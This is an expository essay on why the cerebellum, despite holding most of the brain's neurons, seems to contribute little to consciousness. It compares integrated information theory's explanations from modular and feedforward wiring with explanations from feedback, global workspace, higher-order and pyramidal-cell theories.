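# The cerebellum as evidence that large neural structures can lack consciousness

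## The cerebellum's neurons and wiring, and the argument built on them

The cerebellum is a tightly folded structure at the back of the brain, beneath the much larger cerebral hemispheres. Every vertebrate has one. Its best-established job is to coordinate movements rather than start them. People with a damaged cerebellum overshoot when they reach, stagger when they walk and slur their speech. Neuroscientists now also connect it with language, emotion and some kinds of thinking.

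The cerebellum interests consciousness researchers because it holds roughly four in five of the human brain's neurons, yet people who lose it, and the few who are born without one, remain conscious. The cerebral cortex, the outer sheet of the hemispheres, has far fewer neurons, but severe damage to it can end consciousness. Competing theories of consciousness give different explanations for this difference. The answer would also help people who want to reproduce brain circuits in computer models know which circuits carry little risk of reproducing experience too.

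In this debate, a system is conscious, or has experience, if there is something it is like to be that system, whether or not it can say so. Even a dull ache or a blur of colour counts. A report is any word, movement or signal by which a subject shows what it experiences. A subject can have experiences without reporting them. For example, a surgical patient whose anaesthetic has failed, but whose muscle relaxant is still working, may feel everything and report nothing. The distinction matters here because researchers learn about experience almost entirely through reports, and the cerebellum cannot make reports on its own.

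### Counting the neurons

Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, put the number of neurons in the human brain at 86 billion, based on a count by Azevedo and colleagues that year. The cerebellum has 69 billion of these neurons and weighs 154 grams, while the cerebral cortex has 16 billion and weighs 1,233 grams. The cerebellum therefore has about 35 times as many neurons per gram as the cortex.

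To count a brain's neurons, a researcher cuts the brain into its main parts and breaks each one up in a detergent solution. The detergent destroys the cell membranes but, as *All brains are made of this* explains, leaves the membranes of the nuclei whole. The result is a suspension of free nuclei, one per cell. Shaking spreads the nuclei evenly, so the researcher can stain a small sample with a dye that binds DNA, count the nuclei under a microscope and estimate the total. A second stain, for a protein called NeuN that most neurons have in their nuclei, gives the share of the cells that are neurons. Some neurons lack NeuN, among them the large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, but *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* treats such omissions as negligible for a total. That is clearly right for Purkinje cells, because there are so few of them.

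The widely quoted total of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, pointed out that it rests on four male brains, and that such a small sample leaves the male average anywhere between about 73 and 99 billion (a 95 per cent confidence interval). A second group used the same method on the brains of five women aged 71 to 84 and found between 62 and 72 billion. The men's and women's counts do not overlap, and Goriely found no satisfactory explanation in sex, age or brain weight. Roberto Lent, whose group had counted the women's brains, replied in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). He defended the figure and stressed how hard post-mortem work on human brains is, but he also recommended caution in using it.

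The argument about consciousness depends on the ratio of cerebellar to cortical neurons and hardly at all on the total, and an older counting method gives a similar ratio to the newer one. The older method, stereology, estimates cell numbers from samples of thin tissue sections. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014), a review of such work, gives 109 billion cerebellar granule cells for a group of 19 men, against about 23 billion neurons in the male neocortex, which makes up most of the cerebral cortex. The cerebellar count is 40 billion higher than Herculano-Houzel's, but the ratio is 4.7 to one by stereology, compared with 4.3 to one by dissolving the tissue.

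Nearly all of these cells are granule cells, which are excitatory neurons. They have a small cell body and only a handful of short dendrites (the branches on which a neuron receives signals), so the cerebellum can pack them very densely. The same 19 men had on average 28 million Purkinje cells, so granule cells outnumbered them by almost 4,000 to one. Most granule cells appear only after birth. In infant counts, also reported in the review by Walløe and colleagues, the number of granule cells in each half of the cerebellum rises from 5.9 billion at one month to 37.6 billion at ten or eleven months, while the number of Purkinje cells stays about the same.

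The imbalance is much greater in the elephant. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) dissolved the brain of one adult male African elephant and counted its neurons. They found 257 billion, three times as many as in a human brain, and 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum.

| Structure | Human: mass | Human: neurons | Elephant: mass | Elephant: neurons |
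|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum | 154 g | 69 billion | 1,172 g | 250.7 billion |
| Cerebral cortex | 1,233 g | 16 billion | 2,848 g | 5.6 billion |
| Rest of brain | 118 g | 0.7 billion | 565 g | 0.7 billion |
| Whole brain | 1,508 g | 86 billion | 4,619 g | 257 billion |

This elephant's cerebellum had 44.8 neurons for each one in the cerebral cortex, compared with an average of 4.2 in other mammals. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suspect that the extra cells process signals from the trunk, or from the very low sounds elephants use to communicate. *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* (2025) also connects the large cerebellum with the trunk, which contains about 90,000 bundles of muscle.

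The elephant's neuron count shows how badly ranking consciousness by neuron number could go wrong. Such a ranking would place this elephant at three times a human, but its entire lead would come from the cerebellum, which humans can lose and stay conscious. Outside the cerebellum, the elephant has fewer neurons than a person. The count is not evidence about consciousness itself, because it comes from a single animal and nobody knows how an elephant's experience compares with a person's.

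### The path of a signal

The cerebellum's wiring is unusually regular. The same few cell types recur in the same arrangement across the cerebellar cortex, the folded outer sheet that holds nearly all the cerebellum's neurons. One can follow a signal through this wiring from end to end.

The signal arrives on a mossy fibre. Mossy fibres come from many places, including the spinal cord and the organs of balance, but the largest group carries signals from the cerebral cortex by way of the brainstem. Each fibre branches widely and ends on many granule cells, but each granule cell receives input from only about four mossy fibres, according to *Dysmetria and Errors in Predictions*. A granule cell can therefore respond to a small combination of inputs, such as a certain position of the elbow together with a certain command to the hand.

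A granule cell sends impulses along a thin axon that rises towards the surface of the cerebellum and splits there, like the top of a letter T, into two parallel fibres running in opposite directions. These fibres are long for so small a cell. Masoli, Rizza and colleagues (2025), in *The spiny relationship between parallel fibers, climbing fibers, and Purkinje cells*, report lengths of over 3 millimetres in rats and an average of 6.6 millimetres in rhesus monkeys. Purkinje cell dendrites fan out flat across the path of each fibre, which passes through the dendrites of many Purkinje cells and forms lasting connections with about half of those cells.

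Even by low estimates, a single Purkinje cell can receive signals from hundreds of thousands of granule cells. Busch and Hansel (2025), in *Non-allometric expansion and enhanced compartmentalization of Purkinje cell dendrites*, traced five human Purkinje cells and found that the dendrites of a single cell have a total length of 6 to 7 centimetres, more than those of any other neuron in the human brain. From the density of spines, the small knobs where parallel fibres make contact, they calculated that each cell has 400,000 to 600,000 spines, and suggested that it might receive as many as a million inputs. Masoli and colleagues consider the figure of a million disproved and estimate about 360,000 spines.

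The Purkinje cell then signals to the cerebellar nuclei, cell groups deep inside the cerebellum. Purkinje cells are the only output of the cerebellar cortex, and they inhibit their targets. They can release those targets from inhibition by firing less, but they cannot excite them. *Neuronal activity patterns in microcircuits of the cerebellar cortical C3 zone* describes the projection as highly convergent, with many Purkinje cells acting on small territories in the nuclei. The nuclei send signals to the brainstem and, through the thalamus, to the cerebral cortex.

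A second input, the climbing fibre, reaches the Purkinje cell without passing through any granule cell. *Complex Spike Wars* explains that climbing fibres all come from the inferior olive, a group of nuclei in the lower brainstem. An adult mouse Purkinje cell has hundreds of thousands of parallel fibre contacts but typically only one climbing fibre, which wraps round its main branches and makes powerful connections there. Busch and Hansel found human Purkinje cells with more than one climbing fibre. They think this may be more common in people than in mice, since nearly all human Purkinje cells have several main branches that separate fibres could occupy.

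Most neuroscientists think climbing fibres carry a teaching signal. Suppose a reach for a cup goes wide. Cells in the inferior olive fire, and their climbing fibres signal the error to particular Purkinje cells. The parallel fibre contacts that were active at about that time then change in strength, and many weaken. When the same pattern of mossy fibre signals next arrives, the Purkinje cells respond differently, and so do the nuclei.

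Climbing fibres also divide the cerebellar cortex into working units. In the cat, Andersson and Oscarsson found narrow strips of Purkinje cells whose climbing fibres all responded to the same part of the body, such as the nerves of a forelimb. *Cerebellar Modules and Their Role as Operational Cerebellar Processing Units* describes these strips, called microzones, as 50 millimetres long and at least 0.2 millimetres wide. The Purkinje cells of one microzone receive teaching signals from the same source and project to the same small group of cells in the nuclei.

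It is unclear how many microzones the human cerebellum has. *Seeking a unified framework for cerebellar function and dysfunction* gives a figure of several hundred or thousand per cerebellum, each with about 1,000 Purkinje cells. But humans have 28 million Purkinje cells, enough for 28,000 microzones of that size, so the two figures cannot both be right for humans. They may come from smaller animals.

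Microzones differ much more in their teaching signals and output than in their ordinary input. Mossy fibres branch into several microzones, and a parallel fibre as long as those in monkeys could cross about thirty microzones of the minimum width measured in cats. Neighbouring microzones therefore receive much of the same information, but learn different things from it and send the results to different places.

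### How the cerebral cortex differs

Three terms recur in explanations of why the cerebellum might lack experience. A feedforward circuit passes signals from input to output without returning them to earlier cells. In a recurrent circuit, a cell's output can return to influence that cell, directly or through other cells. A modular circuit is divided into parts, with strong interactions within each part and weak ones between parts. All three properties are matters of degree, and a circuit can be both modular and recurrent if its loops stay within the parts.

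The main pathway through the cerebellar cortex is close to purely feedforward. Granule cells excite Purkinje cells, but Purkinje cells do not excite granule cells. Granule cells also do not excite one another, although they make up nearly the whole population of neurons. *Beyond synaptic plasticity* (2026), which presents a computer model of how the cerebellum controls walking, can therefore describe the system as a simple layered network, with the granule cells as the input layer, a microzone as the middle layer and a group of cells in the nuclei as the output layer. The cerebellum does have loops, which run through inhibitory cells inside its cortex and through paths that leave the cerebellum and come back.

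Loops are the norm in the cerebral cortex. Its main excitatory neurons, the pyramidal cells, connect to nearby pyramidal cells, many of which connect back. Loops also link distant regions. For example, a region at the back of the brain that responds to edges sends fibres to regions that respond to whole shapes, and these send fibres back. *Unifying biophysical consciousness theories with MaxCon* describes cortical networks as reciprocally connected. One excitatory cell can excite a second, which excites a third, which acts on the first again, so activity can circulate for some time after the stimulus has gone. The excitatory cells of the cerebellar cortex have no comparable way of keeping one another active.

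### The argument in steps

Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist, made the contrast between the cerebellum and the cerebral cortex a central piece of evidence for his integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's effects on itself exceed those of its separate parts. Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, observed that the cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex, huge numbers of synapses, orderly input from the environment and control over several outputs, yet lesions show that it directly contributes very little to experience. Balduzzi and Tononi (2009), in *Qualia*, added that consciousness is hardly affected when surgeons have to remove the cerebellum. The argument does not depend on Tononi's theory, so people who reject the theory can still accept it. It has five steps, each open to a different kind of dispute.

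1. The human cerebellum is huge and complex. Its size is beyond serious doubt, whatever the right number of billions. Complexity is easier to question, because most of the 69 billion neurons are near-copies of one small cell in a repeating pattern. A sceptic could grant that mere numbers do not produce consciousness and still maintain that the right sort of complexity does.

2. Losing the cerebellum leaves experience nearly intact. This is a clinical claim, and it depends on how closely anyone has looked. *Neuropsychology of Consciousness* (2019) notes that patients with cerebellar lesions have cognitive and emotional deficits, and that its authors knew of no study of conscious thinking in such patients of the kind that others had made after damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. Brain imaging raises a related doubt. In *The complexity of the stream of consciousness*,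 some properties of cerebellar activity varied with a person's level of consciousness. That could mean that the cerebellum contributes to experience, in the sense of being part of what an experience consists in. It could also mean that the cerebellum only modulates experience that arises elsewhere, or simply that its activity follows changes in the rest of the brain.

3. So the cerebellum has no experience. Authors often pass over this step in silence, but it does not follow from the clinical evidence alone. A patient who describes an unchanged inner life after surgery shows that her experience did not need the cerebellum. Her words cannot reveal whether the cerebellum had some experience of its own, separate from hers and without any means of report. Tononi and colleagues themselves leave room for something of the sort: in a passage from 2023, which *Carving Nature at Its Joints* quotes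 and criticises, they allow that groups of neurons in the cerebellum may form small entities distinct from the main conscious one.

4. So size and complexity are not enough for consciousness. If the cerebellum really has no experience, this follows at once, at least for the kind and degree of complexity that the cerebellum has. It is a claim about sufficiency only. A large number of neurons might still be necessary for consciousness, or might enrich the experience of a system that also meets some further condition.

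5. So some feature of organisation makes the difference. Most of the theoretical disagreement falls here. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, point to modular wiring: the cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently, whereas the cerebral cortex combines specialised elements that interact quickly. Rival accounts appeal to missing feedback, to the lack of any means of broadcasting information across the brain, or to the types of cell involved. Anatomists can also dispute whether the cerebellum really has the features that a theory assigns to it. *Modeling the Cerebellar Microcircuit*, for instance, cites recordings in which granule cell inputs did not respect anatomical boundaries and could connect distant modules.

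The last step is also the hardest to complete from the cerebellum alone, because the cerebellar and cerebral cortices differ in many ways. They differ in how much signals loop back, how much distant parts interact, which cells carry the output, whether that output excites or inhibits, and how much of the cell population is a single type. Any one of these differences, or several together, would fit the clinical facts equally well. To choose among them, researchers need either an independently supported theory that identifies which differences matter, or other circuits that have only some of the cerebellum's features.

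## Integrated information theory's explanation from modular wiring

Integrated information theory supplies the argument's last step. It gives a formula for one feature of organisation and uses it to explain why the cerebellum adds nothing to a person's experience. Tononi starts from experience and then turns to brains. In *An information integration theory of consciousness* he compares a person watching a screen go on and off with a photodiode, a simple light sensor that beeps when the screen lights up. Both distinguish light from dark, but the photodiode has only two possible states, while the person who sees light also rules out every other scene she could have seen. Tononi concludes that experience requires a very large repertoire of possible states.

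A large repertoire of states can't be enough for consciousness. A digital camera's sensor chip with a million photodiodes has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible states, and nobody thinks the camera sees anything. The photodiodes don't affect one another, so cutting the chip into a million pieces wouldn't change how each one responds to light. Experience can't be divided this way, since nobody can see the colours of a scene separately from its shapes. Tononi therefore adds a second requirement, integration, which means that a system's parts must affect one another enough for it to work as one thing. His explanation of the cerebellum is, roughly, that it is more like the camera chip than like the cerebral cortex.

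### How the theory defines Φ

Φ, the theory's measure of integrated information, combines the two requirements into a single number, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty that a fair coin toss resolves. The calculation has three stages.

The first stage measures how much one part of a system can affect another. Take a set of elements S, which could be neurons or small groups of neurons, and divide it into two parts, A and B. Replace the outputs of A with random noise, so that A sends B every possible pattern equally often. Then work out how much B's responses depend on what A sent. Tononi calls this quantity effective information:

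EI(A→B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B)

Here H(A) and H(B) are the uncertainty about the state of each part, and H(A,B) is the uncertainty about both together. The result is high if different outputs from A lead to different responses in B, and zero if B does the same thing whatever A sends. Repeating the procedure in the other direction and adding the results gives the total for that division:

EI(A⇄B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

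Because the noise covers every possible output, this measures what the parts could do to each other, not just what they are doing. Tononi accepts the strange consequence that a brain whose neurons were all silent, but ready to respond, would still be conscious.

The second stage looks for the weakest cut, the division across which the parts affect each other least. Cutting off a single element would nearly always win that contest, since one element can carry so little information. Tononi therefore divides each total by the most that the smaller part could carry (Hmax), and picks the division with the lowest ratio:

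minimise EI(A⇄B) / min{Hmax(A), Hmax(B)}

Φ(S) is then the effective information across that division, without the correction for size.

The third stage identifies which sets of elements count as single things, called complexes. A set is a complex if its Φ is above zero and it is not part of a larger set with a higher Φ. According to the theory, each complex is a subject of experience, and its Φ is the amount of experience it can have. Elements outside a complex contribute nothing to its experience, however strongly they influence the complex.

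For example, suppose two cells can each be on or off, and each copies the other's last state. If noise turns the first cell on or off with equal probability, the second cell copies the result, so the effective information from the first to the second is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit in the other direction. Two cells can be divided in only one way, so Φ is 2 bits. If we add a third cell with no connections to the others, the effective information between it and the pair is zero. Φ for all three cells is therefore zero, and the pair remains the only complex.

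### Tononi's simulations

To find which kinds of wiring give high Φ, Tononi then took a simulated network with random connection strengths and adjusted them to make Φ as large as possible, reaching 74 bits. In the networks with the highest Φ, different elements had different patterns of connections, and every element could reach every other. Φ dropped considerably when he made the connections uniform or rearranged them into small modules. He argues that the cerebral cortex has both properties, since its areas specialise in things such as colour, movement or planning, and dense connections within and between the areas let them interact quickly.

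*An information integration theory of consciousness* models the cerebellum as a network of 24 elements in three modules of eight, with strong connections inside each module and little interaction between them. This network split into three complexes, one for each module, each with a Φ of 20 bits. Tononi treats the cerebellum this way because patches of its cortex tend to become active independently of one another, with little interaction possible between distant patches. He infers that the cerebellum forms many small complexes of low Φ, and thinks this arrangement suits a structure that has to learn routines and run them quickly without effort. He gives the same explanation for why people do not experience the brainstem circuits that regulate their blood pressure.

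The explanation is attractive because it does not depend on size. Suppose more of these 20-bit modules are arranged in a row, each exchanging just 2 bits with the next. The weakest cut, through the middle of the row, crosses only one boundary, so the whole row has a Φ of 2 bits whether it contains two modules, four or 28,000. Adding modules increases the number of complexes, but the largest Φ anywhere in the system stays at 20 bits. A structure with 69 billion neurons could therefore have less integrated information than a much smaller one.

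The result depends on how the new modules connect to the old ones. Suppose that every module exchanges a tenth of a bit with every other module, instead of 2 bits with its neighbours. With 30 modules, a cut into two halves of 15 crosses 225 pairs (15 times 15). If their effects simply add up, the total is 22.5 bits, more than the 20 bits inside each module. All 30 modules would then belong to one complex, although each link between them is far weaker than the links in the row. An anatomist would therefore have to show that few interactions cross some cut through the whole cerebellum, as well as that any two modules interact weakly. It is uncertain whether such a cut exists, because a single parallel fibre can run across many microzones.

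### Why one-way wiring came to matter

The 2004 explanation did not attribute the cerebellum's lack of experience to feedforward wiring, although accounts of the theory often do. It could not have, because purely feedforward networks could also form complexes. *An information integration theory of consciousness* gives the example of a chain of four elements, with connections running only from each element to the next, that formed a single complex with a Φ of 10 bits. A network in which one element drove three others had the same value.

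This is because effective information is the sum of the values for both directions across a cut. Any cut through the chain severs at least one forward connection, so the sum is above zero even though the backward direction adds nothing. On the original definition, a purely feedforward cerebellum could therefore have been one large complex if its parts had been connected well enough, which is why the explanation had to come from modularity.

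This changed in version 3.0 of the theory, which Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) presented in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*. In that version, a cut removes the connections in one direction only. The next version keeps such cuts, and Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) explain the reason most clearly in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They hold that experience exists for the system that has it, so what counts as part of the system must be settled from within. A part that cannot affect the rest, or cannot be affected by it, does not count. The first element of the chain affects the others but they do not affect it, so it is more like an outside input.

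Version 4.0 measures how much a cut lowers the probability of the state that the system's current state brings about. On the effect side, the formula for a given cut is:

φe = p × log₂(p / p_cut)

Here p is the probability of that next state when the system is intact, and p_cut is its probability when noise replaces the severed connections. A matching quantity, φc, is calculated for the system's causes. The system's score for that cut, φs, is the smaller of the two quantities, and its overall score is the value at its weakest cut. In the chain, no connections run from the last three elements back to the first, so a cut in that direction removes nothing and p_cut equals p. The ratio is therefore 1, its logarithm is 0, and the whole chain scores zero.

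A system scores zero unless every element can influence every other, directly or through intermediaries. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that a purely feedforward system cannot be conscious, even if it behaves exactly like one that is. A closely related conclusion of the theory is that ordinary computers would experience little or nothing. But parts of a system can score above zero even when the whole scores zero. Albantakis and colleagues describe a three-unit network that scores zero because one unit drives the other two and receives no input from them. The network then breaks up into two smaller complexes.

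The new version of the theory still uses modularity. Albantakis and colleagues analyse a network of six units in three pairs, with strong connections inside each pair and weak ones between pairs. The network splits into three complexes, one for each pair. They then cite the cerebellum as a real modular structure that adds nothing to consciousness despite its many neurons. They do not mention feedforward wiring there.

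According to the theory, a circuit needs feedback to have any experience, and two other six-unit networks in the same work show that it also needs rich cross-connections to have much. Version 4.0 uses φs to decide which sets of units are complexes and a separate quantity, still written Φ, to measure how much experience a complex has. This Φ adds up all the irreducible causes and effects inside the complex, along with the ways they overlap, so its values cannot be compared with those from 2004. A ring in which each unit copies the one before it is a single complex, because every unit can influence every other, but its Φ is only 7.65. A lattice with more varied connections has a Φ of 6,747, nearly 900 times as much.

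Under integrated information theory, either modular or one-way wiring would prevent the cerebellum from having a large experience, but the two have slightly different implications. If the cerebellum is modular but has loops inside each module, it should contain many very small complexes. If the path from granule cells to Purkinje cells to the nuclei were strictly one-way, those cells could not form even small complexes together. The cerebellar cortex has loops through inhibitory cells, so the first description is probably closer. In that case, the theory implies that the cerebellum has some experience.

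### What the cerebellum can prove about the theory

Johnjoe McFadden, who defends a rival theory that identifies consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field, doubts that anyone has shown the cerebellum's Φ to be low. In *Carving Nature at Its Joints* (2023), he complains that nobody has ever tried to calculate it and that the theory's proponents rely on toy networks that grossly understate the cerebellum's complexity. He gives the toy network's size as 12 elements, whereas the 2004 network had 24 and the 2022 network has six. All three figures are far below the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons.

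An exact calculation is out of reach. Even the 24-element network contains almost 17 million sets of elements, each of which might be a complex, and every further element doubles that number. Albantakis and colleagues accept that a full analysis is feasible only for idealised systems of a few units. They add that nobody could make all the observations and manipulations needed to describe a real brain. McFadden relays Barrett and Mediano's argument that the problem is more fundamental, because Φ is well defined only for imaginary systems whose elements are indivisible and change state in discrete steps.

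But the explanation from modularity needs only an upper limit on Φ, not an exact value, and the 2004 definition gives a simple way to get one. If a system is divided into two halves that could each carry the same amount of information, its Φ can't exceed the effective information that crosses between them. This is because the weakest cut must have at least as low a ratio of effective information to the capacity of its smaller side, and that side can't have more than half the system's capacity. So a good estimate of the effective information between two such halves of the cerebellum would set an upper limit on Φ for the whole, and researchers could then do the same for smaller regions. McFadden is right that the toy networks are no substitute for this, because they show what follows if the cerebellum is modular in the required sense, but not whether it is.

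The cerebellum is at best weak evidence for integrated information theory in particular. *The Problem with Phi* (Cerullo, 2015) showed this by inventing a competitor, Circular Coordinated Message Theory, with a deliberately trivial basis, the supposedly self-evident principle that consciousness involves information travelling round feedback loops. Its measure, Omicron, is the amount of information circulating in the whole system minus the amount circulating in a minimal partition of it. Cerullo also reused the photodiode example. Under his theory, a photodiode is unconscious because it circulates no information, while a person's brain keeps circulating signals between the cortex and the thalamus.

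The invented theory also explains why the cerebellum is unconscious. Cerebellar modules lack connections to one another, so information circulates poorly among them and Omicron is low. The theory accounts for patients whose surgeons have cut the main connection between the two hemispheres, too. Tononi holds that such patients have two separate streams of experience, and Cerullo's theory gives the same result because each hemisphere keeps its own loops. If a theory made up for the purpose explains these facts as well as the original does, the facts don't show that the original is true.

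I would not be surprised if readers found the invented theory rather sensible, and serious theories do make feedback the key to consciousness.

Cerullo's argument works against any claim that the cerebellum favours one theory over others that also penalise poor communication between modules. To tell these theories apart, researchers would have to study circuits on which they disagree. One candidate is the set of loops that run from the cortex through the basal ganglia (cell groups deep in the hemispheres) and the thalamus, and back to the cortex. Information circulates in these loops, but Albantakis and colleagues think they do not contribute directly to experience. Integrated information theory also has consequences that few rivals would share. For example, it implies that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have a very high Φ, which Tononi accepted in an exchange with the computer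 scientist Scott Aaronson.

Cerullo also suggests a simpler explanation, that the cerebellum is unconscious because it supports and coordinates planned movements and has little to do with functions such as attention that he considers central to consciousness. This is harder to defend now that neuroscientists connect the cerebellum with language, emotion and thinking. It would also need to explain why attention should come with experience when coordination does not.

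### Small experiences and shared signals

McFadden's other objection concerns the small entities that Tononi and colleagues allow in the cerebellum. In the passage that *Carving Nature at Its Joints* quotes, they dismiss these as "ontological dust". McFadden takes the passage as a sign that the theory no longer makes the cerebellum unconscious. But the 2004 explanation already gave the cerebellum many small complexes and defined complexes as subjects of experience. The theory has always explained why the cerebellum contributes nothing to the experience of the person it belongs to, but it does not support the stronger claim that the cerebellum has no experience at all.

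McFadden also doubts that cerebellar complexes could be separate from the main complex, which the theory identifies with the person's own experience. Since version 3.0, the theory has not allowed complexes to overlap, and he finds it hard to see how any part of the cerebellum could avoid overlapping with the cortex, which connects to nearly every region of the brain.

This confuses exchanging signals with overlapping. Complexes overlap if they share elements, and two sets of neurons can exchange signals without sharing any neurons. *An information integration theory of consciousness* allows for this with "ports" through which a complex receives signals from outside and sends them out. Tononi's clearest example is the retina, which largely determines what a sighted person sees. Someone who loses their retinas as an adult can still have vivid visual dreams, so the retina seems to influence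 visual experience without being part of it. Tononi also attached parallel loops to a simulated main complex, modelling them on loops such as those from the cortex through the cerebellum and back. They generally didn't change which elements belonged to the complex, because the larger set that included the loops could integrate only the limited information passing through each one.

So connections to the cortex do not by themselves make the cerebellum part of a person's experience. They could if they were rich enough, so McFadden's worry remains partly justified. Tononi's simulation used separate loops by design, and it would not settle the question if real cerebellar loops mixed their signals extensively.

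### The dispute over testability

In 2025 *Nature Neuroscience* published *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, a commentary by a group of researchers who signed as IIT-Concerned. They argued that integrated information theory is unscientific because its core claims cannot be tested even in principle. Tononi and colleagues replied in the same journal, in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, that the theory explains the presence and quality of experience in objective terms that experiments can test. They saw the dispute as a clash between their own approach, which starts from experience, and one that equates consciousness with the functions a brain performs.

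The theory does make predictions that could fail. According to Albantakis and colleagues, the part of the brain with the highest φs must be the part that clinical and experimental evidence identifies as the seat of experience. They also predict that neurons in the main complex contribute to experience even while silent, but stop contributing if they are disabled and cannot fire. They add that crude approximations of Φ have distinguished conscious from unconscious people. *Carving Nature at Its Joints* observes that most clinical uses of brain-wave recordings rely on simpler measures not derived from the theory, so this success is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems.

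Integrated information theory predicts that a person's experience would survive the loss of her cerebellum, which doctors can check, at least as far as her reports go. The theory also implies that her cerebellum contained thousands of tiny experiences of its own. Nobody knows how to check this, since none of them could ever produce a report. The critics' charge that the theory is untestable fits this second claim much better than the first.

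Researchers can test the anatomical premise, that the cerebellum's wiring is modular, without settling what consciousness is. Tononi proposed stimulating small groups of neurons while recording from others to find out which belong to the main complex. The same method would show how much disturbing one patch of cerebellar cortex changes activity in distant patches. If that activity changed greatly and in many different ways, the explanation from modularity would fail, regardless of what patients report.

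## Explanations from feedback, broadcasting and cell type

Most rivals of integrated information theory also exclude the cerebellum from a person's experience, but for other reasons. In 2022, the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness held a public debate on integrated information theory and three of its rivals, recurrent processing theory, global neuronal workspace theory and the higher-order theories (Mudrik, 2025). None of these three rivals took the cerebellum as its starting point. Two other accounts, one based on a type of cortical cell and the other on the brain's electromagnetic field, include an explicit conclusion about the cerebellum.

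### Feedback

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme based recurrent processing theory on experiments with vision. When a picture appears, signals sweep forward from the eye through the visual areas of the cortex. Lamme holds that this first sweep is unconscious, and that a person sees the picture only when later areas send signals back to the cells the sweep activated.

Part of his evidence comes from masking, in which an experimenter shows one stimulus and then, perhaps 40 milliseconds later, a second. The viewer does not see the first stimulus, though it still sets off a forward sweep. Lamme's explanation is that the sweep from the second stimulus suppresses the feedback. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) describe a related finding in *The Unfolding Argument*. When people see a figure against a background, activity in the visual cortex is higher from about 100 milliseconds onwards. This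 extra activity is missing under a mask or anaesthesia.

These experiments concern the visual cortex, but *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"* gives the general hypothesis that a system is conscious if and only if later stages of its processing feed back to earlier ones. The cerebellum's main pathway runs one way, so by this hypothesis the cerebellum should have no experience. This inference from the general claim is shaky, because the cerebellar cortex also has loops through inhibitory cells. Read literally, the hypothesis implies that those loops have some experience. A defender could also require excitatory cells that keep one another active, or signals that return from a higher area, but would then need evidence for the extra condition.

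The theory also gives more reason to doubt that patients' reports can show that the cerebellum is unconscious. Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition*, summarise it as linking experience with local feedback and reportability with global feedback. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* concludes that, in Lamme's model, a missing report cannot show that experience is missing.

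Feedback may also not be what makes processing conscious. According to *Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?* (2010), people may consciously grasp the gist of a scene without feedback, while recordings show feedback in the visual cortex for objects that the viewer does not see. *V1 as an egocentric cognitive map* argues that one-way processing in the primary visual cortex reflects what we see, while feedback reflects what we think about it. If so, the cerebellum's one-way wiring can't be what keeps it unconscious. This is a minority view, as *The Role of Top-Down Modulation in Shaping Sensory Processing Across Brain States* finds that most theories of the neural mechanisms of consciousness give feedback a key role.

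### Broadcasting and higher-order representation

The psychologist Bernard Baars originated workspace theory, and Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a neuronal version. In this theory, many specialised processors work unconsciously and in parallel. They compete for a workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts the winning information to the systems for memory, planning and speech. Dehaene and Changeux add "ignition", a sudden rise in synchronised activity that spreads the information across the brain. They place the workspace mainly in frontal and parietal cortex. *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness* (Aru, Suzuki and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the findings behind the theory, that visible words strongly activated a network of those regions, while the same words when masked did not.

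The cerebellum would count as one of the specialised processors. Its output reaches the cortex through the thalamus, so its results can enter the workspace, but its internal computations cannot. This is an inference from Dehaene's version of the theory, but Baars and colleagues did discuss the cerebellum, in a passage that *Carving Nature at Its Joints* quotes. They describe "modular clusters that can run independently of each other" and contrast these with the cortex and thalamus, where any patch of tissue can interact with any other. That is close to Tononi's explanation. McFadden objects that this explanation is added to workspace theory and does not follow from it. He argues that the theory defines a workspace by its function, and that the bloodstream also pools signals from many sources and carries them to every organ.

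His complaint applies inside the cerebellum too. A parallel fibre delivers one granule cell's signal to many Purkinje cells, which is a kind of broadcast. A workspace theorist can answer that the cerebellum has no limited-capacity workspace for which signals compete, and that Purkinje cells can't use the signals they receive for memory, planning or speech. This answer seems fair, but the second point is about the cerebellum's place in the brain and has little to do with its tissue.

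On higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if another mental state represents it. To see red consciously, a person needs a representation of red and a second representation of the first. *Unifying biophysical consciousness theories with MaxCon* notes that these theories usually place the second representation in the prefrontal cortex. On such a theory, the cerebellum's states stay unconscious because nothing in the prefrontal cortex represents them, though this is again an inference.

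The higher-order explanation is also less secure than it looks. Many neuroscientists think that the cerebellum receives copies of motor commands and predicts their results, so it represents something about the activity of other brain regions. A higher-order theorist would have to explain why this does not count as higher-order representation. The most likely explanation is that a prediction about where an arm will be is about the body, not the person's own mental states, but this is harder to defend for the parts of the cerebellum that neuroscientists link to language and thinking.

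### Pyramidal cells and their loops

Aru and colleagues connect experience with one kind of neuron, the pyramidal cells in layer 5 of the six-layered cortex. Dendrites around the base of each cell receive specific sensory signals, while a tuft of dendrites near the surface of the cortex receives signals from higher cortical areas and from parts of the thalamus that help to control wakefulness. If both sets of dendrites are active at about the same time, the cell is much more likely to fire a burst of impulses. According to *Laminar specificity of the auditory perceptual awareness negativity*, enough excitation in the tuft sets off a calcium spike, which amplifies the cell's output.

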